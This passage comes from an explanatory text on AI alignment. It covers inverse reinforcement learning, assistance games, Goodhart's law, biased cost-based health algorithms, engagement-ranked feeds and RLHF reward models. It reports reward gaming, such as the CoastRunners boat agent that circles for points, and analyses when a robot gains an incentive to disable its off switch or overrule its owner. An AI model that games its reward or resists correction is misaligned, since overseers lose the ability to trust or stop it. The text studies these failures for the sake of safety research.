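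Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose a reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as much as possible. A program could limit rewards to between −1 and 1, and maximise the total difference in value between the cells the person moves to and the cells they could have moved to instead. In the corridor, this gives rewards of −1, −1 and 1, from left to right. This method rules out the zero reward, but it also assumes that the person likes the right cell. If the person was only avoiding the left cell, an assistant with this reward might use resources to move them from the middle to the right for no benefit.

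People's choices also reflect what they expect to happen later. Someone may choose a car partly for how well it will age, as Van Roy notes, and an observer can then mistake a means for an end. A small mistake of this kind can do great damage. In a made-up version of Van Roy's example, an agent waits an average of 50 steps for an opportunity, spends one step in an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal worth 100 and starts waiting again. An average cycle takes 52 steps and earns 99, or about 1.9 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5 instead, because people seemed to value getting there. By the learned reward, an agent that can stay in that state earns 5 per step, compared with about 2.0 for completing the cycle. It stays, and its true reward is −1 per step.

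### Values or mistakes?

More observation removes some of this ambiguity. A person who always acts optimally will eventually show, in other corridors, whether they like the right cell or dislike the left one. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no amount of observation is enough if the person may also make mistakes.

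Consider an office worker who takes crisps instead of an apple every afternoon. Here are three explanations:

| Value of crisps | Value of apple | How the worker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | takes the best option |
| 0 | 1 | takes the worst option |
| 0 | 0 | takes crisps out of habit |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, but a helpful assistant should bring crisps if the first is true and an apple if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann call the way a person turns a reward R into a policy π a planner, p, so an explanation is a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy. Any pair that fits also has an opposite that fits, with the reward reversed and a planner that optimises for the reverse of whatever reward it is given. Both results hold even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation,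 so further observation can't help.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The explanations in the table are very simple, because each needs little more than a description of what the worker does. A more realistic explanation might be that the worker prefers apples but gives in to hunger in the afternoon. This needs a longer program, because it also has to describe when hunger takes over and how strongly. Reversing both the reward and the planner in this explanation adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't be used to choose between the original and the reversed version.

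The argument has a gap because simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable but don't fully define a reasonable one. They also conjecture, citing evidence from psychology, that realistic explanations are always more complex.

They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour that can't be worked out from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions whenever they judge each other, and they often agree, but they disagree about some cases, such as which choices are rational in Allais's lotteries.

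Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, which means they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and β sets how random the person's choices are. If the worker takes crisps on nine days out of ten and β is 1, the formula implies that crisps are worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than an apple, and that choosing the apple is a mistake. If the worker really prefers apples but regularly gives in to hunger, this conclusion is wrong, and more days of the same behaviour will make it look more certain.

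### The written reward as evidence

Designers do usually write a reward, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence about the true reward. The paper assumes that the written reward tends to lead to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. In other situations, it may not be a reliable guide to the true reward.

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, and the designer writes the weights w̃ while thinking of a training environment M. The robot's belief about the true weights is then:

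**P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)**

P(w) is the belief before seeing the written reward. The term w·φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in M. Here a larger β means a more reliable designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so w gains support only if the written reward does well compared with the alternatives.

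In the paper's example, a designer called Alice builds a robot to cross grass and dirt, and it later meets lava. The simplified version here uses made-up numbers. In training, the robot can take either six steps on dirt or four steps, three of them on grass. Each step carries a penalty of 1. Alice can add a further penalty of 2 for each grass cell or leave it out. She adds it, so the robot takes the dirt route. She never mentions lava, so its weight in the objective she writes is zero.

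The robot considers two possible true weights for grass, −2 and 0, and three for lava, −20, 0 and +20, all equally likely at first. If the true weight for grass is −2, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −10, so with β = 1 the probability that Alice would write the penalty is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or 98%. If the true weight is 0, the grass route is worth −4 and she would write the penalty only 12% of the time. The robot now gives the −2 weight a probability of 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%. Its beliefs about lava don't change, because the lava weight makes no difference in a place without lava.

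The robot then has to choose between a five-step route that crosses one cell of lava and a nine-step detour on dirt:

| Route | Lava is −20 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through lava | −25 | −5 | 15 | −5 | −25 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that follows the written reward crosses the lava because that route has the higher score, −5. A robot that maximises the average reward also crosses it, even though it takes its uncertainty into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

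In simulations, a robot using this method reliably avoided lava when it had a feature for each terrain. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and no feature for lava, but it did less well when a classifier had first labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as a target.

This caution also keeps the robot away from good things. It would avoid lava worth +20, just as it would avoid a pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also depends on where each possible reward has its zero. Adding 30 to both routes in the "Lava is −20" column doesn't change which route is better in that column, but it raises the worst case for crossing lava to −5, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured each reward against a reference point, and found that the average features from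 training worked best as that point.

The robot also needs a prior belief that includes something close to the true reward. If it sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of those colours is unlikely to express what Alice wants. The robot can also be wrong about which situations she had in mind.

### Games with a shared objective

A robot that is unsure about lava could simply ask. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters θ that determine it. They try to maximise:

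**expected total of γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)**

Here a_H is the person's action and a_R the machine's. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that the behaviour that is best for a person acting alone may not be best in such a game, because the person can also teach the machine. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. The robot can tell the shape from the first block if the person places it to the side for one shape and on top for the other, but it learns nothing if the person would place the block the same way for both.

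Stuart Russell, who worked on both inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, argued in 2019 that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI, according to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). Uncertainty about its objective may give a machine a reason to let people stop it, which it would not have if it were certain.

Suppose a robot calculates that its plan has a 60% chance of gaining 10 for its owner and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. This partly answers Wiener's worry about machines that people can't correct, although the owner still has to recognise a bad plan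 in time.

The incentive weakens when the owner makes mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3. Above 40%, waiting is worth less than 2 and the robot does better by ignoring the owner. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version for repeated orders. A robot with a correct model should always obey a perfectly rational person, but it can do better than literal obedience when the person is fallible. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

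### When the right variable is missing

All this depends on the robot's model being correct. Suppose a passenger is afraid of bridges, but the car's model includes only two possible goals, saving money and saving time. The model assumes that the passenger picks the route that fits their goal 75% of the time. On five trips, the fast route crosses a toll bridge, and the passenger orders the slow, free road. Each order is three times as likely if the goal is to save money, so after five trips the model's odds are 3⁵ = 243 to 1 in favour of that goal, a probability of 99.6%.

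On the sixth trip, the passenger can take a slow, free bridge or a fast toll tunnel, and orders the car to take the tunnel. The order only lowers the odds to 81 to 1, so the car overrules it and takes the bridge. More trips like the first five would have raised the odds further.

If the example includes a third possibility, that the passenger avoids bridges, and all three are equally likely at the start, then saving money and avoiding bridges are tied at just under 50% each after five trips. The order to take the tunnel then raises the probability of avoiding bridges to about 75%, and the car obeys.

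Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should, while robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more. A robot with missing features could do worse than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues suggest erring towards a more complex model. Extra terms could make Samuel's program play worse, but here they mainly make the robot slower to overrule someone.

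A robot can sometimes notice that a variable is missing. If the passenger orders a route that is both slower and more expensive, wanting to save time, money or both can't explain the order. Milli and colleagues use a related test. If a robot chooses the preferences that best fit the orders so far, it should nearly always obey the first order. Refusing that order suggests that the robot's model is incomplete and that it should be more obedient. This wouldn't have helped the bridge-averse passenger, whose first five orders all had a plausible explanation.

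*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that being uncertain about which utility function a person has is different from being uncertain whether the person has one. A machine may also change the environment so much that a reward inferred from earlier behaviour no longer applies.

A partial answer is to let preferences change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow a different preference in every round, but the sequence must be fixed before the game begins. They prove that there are fundamental limits on what can be learned if an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds. The objection therefore still applies where it matters most, when the machine's own actions affect what people want.

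### The cost of solving the game

Even with the right variables, an assistance game is hard to solve. The machine has to plan for every θ it considers possible and for everything the person's future actions might reveal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a simple game in which the person sees the current preference and acts, then the assistant responds. With only ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies.

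There are efficient learning algorithms whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so particular games may be much easier. The 63% guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do.

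Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments in a version of the building game *Minecraft*. A person tries to build a house whose design the assistant can't see, and each correct block gives both players a reward of 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training almost every block it placed was wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

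AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure to plan from these predictions. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only 3% and reduced the person's actions by about four.

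Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

This is good evidence that large assistance games are not hopeless in practice. It does not test the missing-variable problem, because every goal was an arrangement of blocks and the network could represent all of them. For example, a player who wanted to build the house slowly, for pleasure, could not have told the assistant.

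### Assistants that decide when to ask

Language models make it easier to describe goals that nobody listed in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating a conversation as an assistance game in which θ is a written description of the user's task. They hope this could replace reward models trained on human ratings, which are now a standard part of training chatbots.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea without further training. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model suggest several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

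For example, suppose an assistant is 70% sure what a user wants. The right result is worth 10 points, and asking a question first subtracts 1. If the assistant gets only one attempt, acting is worth 7 on average and asking is worth 9, so it should ask. If the user can correct a wrong result and the correction also subtracts 1, acting first is worth 7 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 on average, so it should act.

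In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Other language models asked fewer questions when they spent more effort on reasoning. A language model simulated the users, so results with people may differ. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, because exact planning is intractable.

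An open-ended list of goals still fails if the language model never suggests the right one or dismisses it too soon. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested how well assistants work out a user's task through conversation. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models generally ranked the correct task higher than the smaller one did. But on a set of command-line tasks, the larger model was confidently wrong in 17.9% of cases, compared with 4.8% for the smaller. It was confidently right in 27.4%, so when it was confident enough to need no further questions, it was wrong about two times in five.

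## From 2016: systems that optimised the wrong measure

Designers of most systems in use choose a quantity that somebody already records, such as a game score, a hospital bill or a click, and train the system to maximise or predict it, without asking people what they want. The best-known warning about this practice comes from monetary policy.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s the Bank of England tried to limit the growth of the money supply. Economists had found a stable relationship between interest rates, national income and the amount of money people held, so the Bank expected to control the money supply through interest rates. In 1971 it lifted its direct limits on bank lending. Banks then competed for deposits by offering higher interest, and the money supply grew much faster than the old relationship predicted. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank, concluded in 1975 that a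 statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The regularity had described how banks and depositors behaved under the old rules, and the new policy changed their behaviour. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than Goodhart's, in which regularities only tend to collapse. The simulations by Pan and colleagues fit the weaker version, since some misspecified rewards did no harm.

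The law also applies beyond machines. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that received fish for bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin hid litter in a corner and tore off small pieces to earn more fish.

An optimiser can also make a statistical relationship stop holding when nobody is reacting to a policy. The highway program, for example, raised the average speed by parking a car on the ramp, but this didn't shorten commutes. Researchers later sorted these failures into four kinds.

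### A boat that never finished the race

In December 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described an agent trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The true objective was to finish the race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward because the game already supplied it, and assumed it would reflect good racing.

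The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after a boat hit them. It drove in circles, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, and it never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

A reward that counted each target only once would have removed the reason to circle. The state would then have to record which targets the boat had already hit, as with the flags in the corridor problem. Amodei and Clark suggested more general fixes, such as training the agent on human demonstrations or feedback.

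Rudner and Toner call the true objective the ideal specification and the proxy the design specification. They call what the system actually does the revealed specification, which for the boat was driving in circles. Anyone watching the boat could see the mismatch within minutes, but they are more concerned about errors that become apparent only over long periods or when many people use a system.

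### Predicting cost instead of need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose candidates. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*. Unusually for outsiders, they had access to its inputs, predictions and objective.

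The true objective was to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Benefit is hard to predict because it means comparing each patient's future with and without the extra care. Hospitals therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The developers then used the next year's medical spending as a proxy for need, so the target variable was two steps away from the true objective.

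This choice seemed reasonable because insurance records already contained spending, sicker patients usually cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The algorithm predicted spending from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

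Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic identification with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

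The algorithm predicted costs well, as it was designed to. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar health care costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower on average. All the patients had insurance, so to explain the gap Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors.

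Better predictions would not have helped. Suppose one patient has six conditions and the health system spends $1,500 on each, while another has five conditions and it spends $2,000 on each. A perfect predictor of cost would give the second patient priority, by $10,000 to $9,000, although the first is sicker. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't change this, because the difference is in the target variable. The gap between cost and need existed before anyone used the algorithm, so this failure, unlike the one at the Bank of England, didn't require a regularity to collapse.

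To test other targets, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same inputs. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients that each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Trained to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
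|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three algorithms perform fairly similarly overall, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. Avoidable cost fits the programmes' purpose better than total cost, because they work mainly by preventing emergencies and can increase spending on primary care. Total cost was therefore not clearly the best choice even for saving money.

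Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. That figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index combining predicted health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias, although it doesn't show whether the newly selected patients would benefit most from the programme.

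### Does the variable measure the thing meant?

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, which no instrument can read directly. They call such a concept a construct. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct and not something else. Several questions help to test this, and medical cost gives mixed answers as a measure of need:

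- Does it cover the whole concept? No, because an illness that nobody treats costs nothing.
- Does it agree with other measures of the same concept? Broadly, because costs and chronic conditions tend to rise together.
- Does it also respond to something else? Yes, it rises with access to care.
- Does it mean the same thing for different groups? No, as the $1,801 gap shows.
- What happens when people act on it? Sicker patients lose places to healthier ones.

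Checking only the overall correlation would have made cost look like a good measure. The industry's usual test, which the Society of Actuaries used to compare ten leading algorithms, measured how accurately they predicted cost. It couldn't show that cost was a bad target because it used cost as the standard.

Modellers can find such faults by drawing a diagram of what causes the measured variable. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend asking how access to health care affects costs and how ethnicity affects access, even when nobody has recorded access. Data alone usually can't settle which causal diagram is correct, so the modeller also needs experiments and expert knowledge.

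Amazon built a hiring tool whose target had a similar fault. According to Rudner and Toner, the tool learned from the résumés of people the company had hired, so it rated applicants by their resemblance to past employees instead of their ability. After several months, engineers found that it gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

A better measure can still have some of the old one's faults. A count of recorded conditions also depends on access to care, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. That is a reason to compare several measures, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests and blood pressure readings, before trusting any of them.

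### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies must choose which of thousands of posts to show each user. Users might want a feed they are glad to have seen, but the usual target variable is engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent on the site. Companies get this data immediately and in huge quantities, and more time on the site gives them more advertising to sell.

In code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking formula multiplied the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight. Part of it was:

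**score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(retweet) + 13.5 × P(reply) + …**

Suppose a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a political insult has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If we ignore the other terms, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 and the insult scores 0.01 + 0.675 = 0.685. The formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. Rudner and Toner say that disinformation and extremist content appear to be very engaging for some users, so a system trained on engagement learns to show it to them.

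Smitha Milli and her colleagues tested Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023 and published the results in 2025 as "Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media". For each participant, they collected ten tweets selected by the algorithm and ten of the most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They then asked the participant about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see it.

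The algorithm selected tweets with more anger and hostility towards political opponents. Participants did not prefer the political tweets it chose, and said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. The experiment therefore found a gap between the tweets that ranking by engagement favours and those users say they want, at least for political content on one platform at one time.

When the researchers reranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feeds contained less anger and hostility. But this ranking could reinforce echo chambers, because people may prefer to hear from their own side. Stated preferences are also a proxy, because people may describe the feed they think they ought to want.

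YouTube has revised its measure more than once. In 2012 it switched from clicks to watch time, since a misleading title can attract clicks without pleasing viewers. It later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trained a model to predict the ratings that others would give. Each revision brought the measure closer to viewer satisfaction, but surveys produce less data than clicks and take longer to collect.

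### Value judgements in the formulation

Even with a valid measure of satisfaction, a company would still have to decide how much to care about its users, its advertisers and everyone else. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) argues that value judgements enter every stage of an optimisation, from choosing variables to applying the result. Calling a decision "optimal" can hide these judgements.

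The objective reflects whose interests count. A company board with union representatives may put more of the earnings into wages and less into dividends than a board without them. Choosing the decision variable is also a judgement, because it defines who is in control and what they may change. An optimisation that sets a regulatory fine may treat the fine as a single dollar amount and leave out the deliberation that normally produces it.

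Whether a value is the objective or a constraint can matter as much as whether it is included at all. Laufer and colleagues compare a private bus company that maximises profit while meeting a minimum standard of access with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Suppose each has ten buses, and a bus earns $300 a day in the city centre but loses $100 a day in a poor outlying district. If the company must run at least two outlying buses, it runs exactly two and makes $2,200 a day. If the agency only has to break even, it runs seven outlying buses and three central ones, with $200 left over. Both formulations include access and money, but access above the minimum doesn't count in the company's objective, just as extra vitamin A didn't count in the choice of the three-food diet.

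Deciding what to include in a problem is also a judgement. A transport authority might choose how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and then set the toll, although each choice affects the other. When a system makes repeated decisions, each one can change the data for the next. Predictive policing software sends officers to places where police have recorded crime. More officers may then record more crime there, which leads the software to send officers back.

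Readers of a finished model can't always tell why a value is missing. In another of Laufer and colleagues' examples, a shirt company minimises its textile costs and switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The designer may not have known about the conditions, or may have left them out on purpose and used the calculation to justify the choice, but the equations look the same in both cases. This analysis uses examples and doesn't measure how common such failures are, but it identifies choices that designers should have to defend.

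### When the right costs make a poor training objective

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that putting people's values into the training objective as accurately as possible can make a system worse, even when those values are correct.

They consider a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case could be fatal, while a false alarm is an inconvenience, so suppose that a miss is 99 times as bad. A common method is to build this ratio into the loss, the error measure that training minimises:

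**loss = −w × ln(p)**

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and w is 99 for images with pneumonia and 1 for the others. If p is 10%, the loss is about 228 for a missed pneumonia and 2.3 for a false alarm.

The alternative is to train with w = 1 throughout, so that the model tries to report the true probability q, and apply the costs afterwards:

**adjusted prediction = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)**

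An X-ray with a 5% probability of pneumonia gets an adjusted prediction of 84%. The adjusted prediction exceeds 50% whenever the original probability is above 1%, so the system still strongly favours false alarms over missed cases.

Autor and colleagues prove that if a model's information about an image implies the probability q, this adjusted value is the best prediction under the weighted loss. Both methods should therefore give the same answer when they have the same information. Any difference in their results must come from what the model learned or how well it turned that into predictions.

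They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from a set of 91,324, and a different kind of network on two standard collections of small photographs. In most tests they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. In one, they weighted each class by its rarity. They ran each method five times and judged both by the weighted loss, the measure that only the first method had trained on. Lower is better:

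| Class given extra weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Rare X-ray findings | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% |
| Cats, among 10 classes | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
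| Maple trees, among 100 classes | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Applying the weights afterwards did better on average than weighted training in every test. In all but the infiltration test, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The effect on final decisions was smaller. A score that gave correct classifications the same weights rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, but did not change for enlarged hearts or infiltration.

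Autor and colleagues' explanation is that a loss function determines both which answer the model gives when it is unsure and how much it gains by becoming less unsure. The 99-to-1 weights set the first correctly but can shrink that gain.

Suppose a model can't tell apart two equally common groups of patients, one with a 20% chance of pneumonia and the other with an 80% chance, so it treats every patient as having a 50% chance. Under the weighted loss, the best prediction for the mixed group is 99%. If the model learns to separate the groups, the best predictions become 96% and 99.7%, which are hardly different. When the two weights are scaled to add up to 1, separating the groups reduces the average loss by only 0.004, compared with 0.096 when the weights are equal.

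In the extreme case, only images with pneumonia have any weight. The model can then get a perfect score by labelling every X-ray "pneumonia", regardless of what the image shows.

A doctor who sends every patient with a risk above 1% for further tests doesn't need to separate 20% from 80%, so the weighted loss matches the doctor's priorities. But a neural network learns by changing its internal numbers in small steps that follow the slope of the loss, and the weighting flattens that slope over most of the range. As a result, the network may miss patterns in the clearer cases that would also have helped with the doubtful ones. Multiplying the whole loss by a larger number would not solve the problem, because engineers would normally reduce the training steps to compensate.

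The experiments support this explanation less firmly than they support the result, because they compare finished predictions and don't isolate the incentive to learn. The weighting also increases the slope at very low probabilities, and Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might work better where the early learning is easy. They also considered a statistical explanation, that equal weights simply use the data more efficiently, but rejected it because the equally weighted model did worse than weighted training when they left its predictions unadjusted. That comparison also shows that the costs can't be ignored altogether.

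The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It covers two kinds of image classification, mostly with one extreme ratio between the weights given to different errors, and earlier work by three of the same researchers on detecting only pneumonia found much smaller effects. Where the result holds, separating prediction from decision also means that a hospital that changes its view of how serious a false alarm is can change one number in the adjustment without retraining the model. But the adjustment can't repair a wrong target variable, because a predictor of medical spending contains the same error about need however the hospital weights errors afterwards.

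## From 2017: reward models learned from human ratings

Developers can take some targets, such as a hospital's costs and diagnoses, from existing records, but no record shows how good a chatbot's answer is. A program can test the answers to some tasks, such as programming, but for most others developers ask people to judge them. Few people could score answers consistently out of 100, but most can say which of two they prefer. A reward model is a neural network trained on these choices to predict how people would rate an output. Developers then use its predictions as the reward for training another system.

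### From choices to a score

Paul Christiano and colleagues applied this method to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discard pairs the person can't compare.

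The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these choices to rewards. It applies the formula for noisily rational people to a choice between two outputs. If outputs A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then:

**P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]**

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

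Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −ln P over those choices. Suppose three people out of four prefer A to B. The sum is 2.77 if the two rewards are equal and 3.19 if A's reward is higher by 3. It is lowest, at 2.25, when A's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives a 75% probability that a person prefers A. A neural network fits thousands of pairs at once and can then score outputs that nobody has rated.

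The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. The size of the difference reflects how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. If 99 out of 100 raters reject an answer because of a spelling mistake, the difference is ln 99, or about 4.6. If a dangerous factual error is hard to spot and only 60 out of 100 reject the answer containing it, the difference is about 0.4.

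The reward model scores a clip by adding up the rewards for its steps, but people also judge where the clip seems to be heading. The model can therefore learn to reward a step that is only useful for reaching a goal. Van Roy gives the example of an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stopped at the top rung. He and Henrik Marklund proposed adding the estimated value of the final state to each clip's score. A clip can then score higher for ending in a promising position, without the model rewarding the position itself.

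### Rewarding answers while staying close to the start

To train a chatbot this way, developers start with a language model already trained on example answers. The model generates several answers to each prompt, people compare them, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to generate answers that the reward model scores highly.

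The reward model has seen only answers like those the starting model writes, so its scores for very different answers are less reliable. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) is the new model's, the objective is:

**maximise Σ π(y) r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)**

**where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]**

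KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it is large when the new model often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

**π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z**

Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula for π\* into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

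Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 1, the better answer's probability rises to e/(e + 1), or about 73%. At β = 0.1, it rises to 99.995%. The table shows the objective for three policies:

| Chance of the better answer | Expected reward | Divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
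| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At β = 1, the model gives the better answer exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts people would choose it. At β = 0.1, the model almost always gives the better answer, even if people chose it only 73% of the time.

A low β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes, and a single mistake can dominate the output, as one wrong entry in Dantzig's food table dominated his menu. Suppose the reward model overrates one bizarre answer, scoring it 2 points above all the others, and the starting model gives that answer once in a million times. At β = 1, the odds of that answer rise about sevenfold, to roughly seven in a million. At β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the model gives that answer 99.8% of the time.

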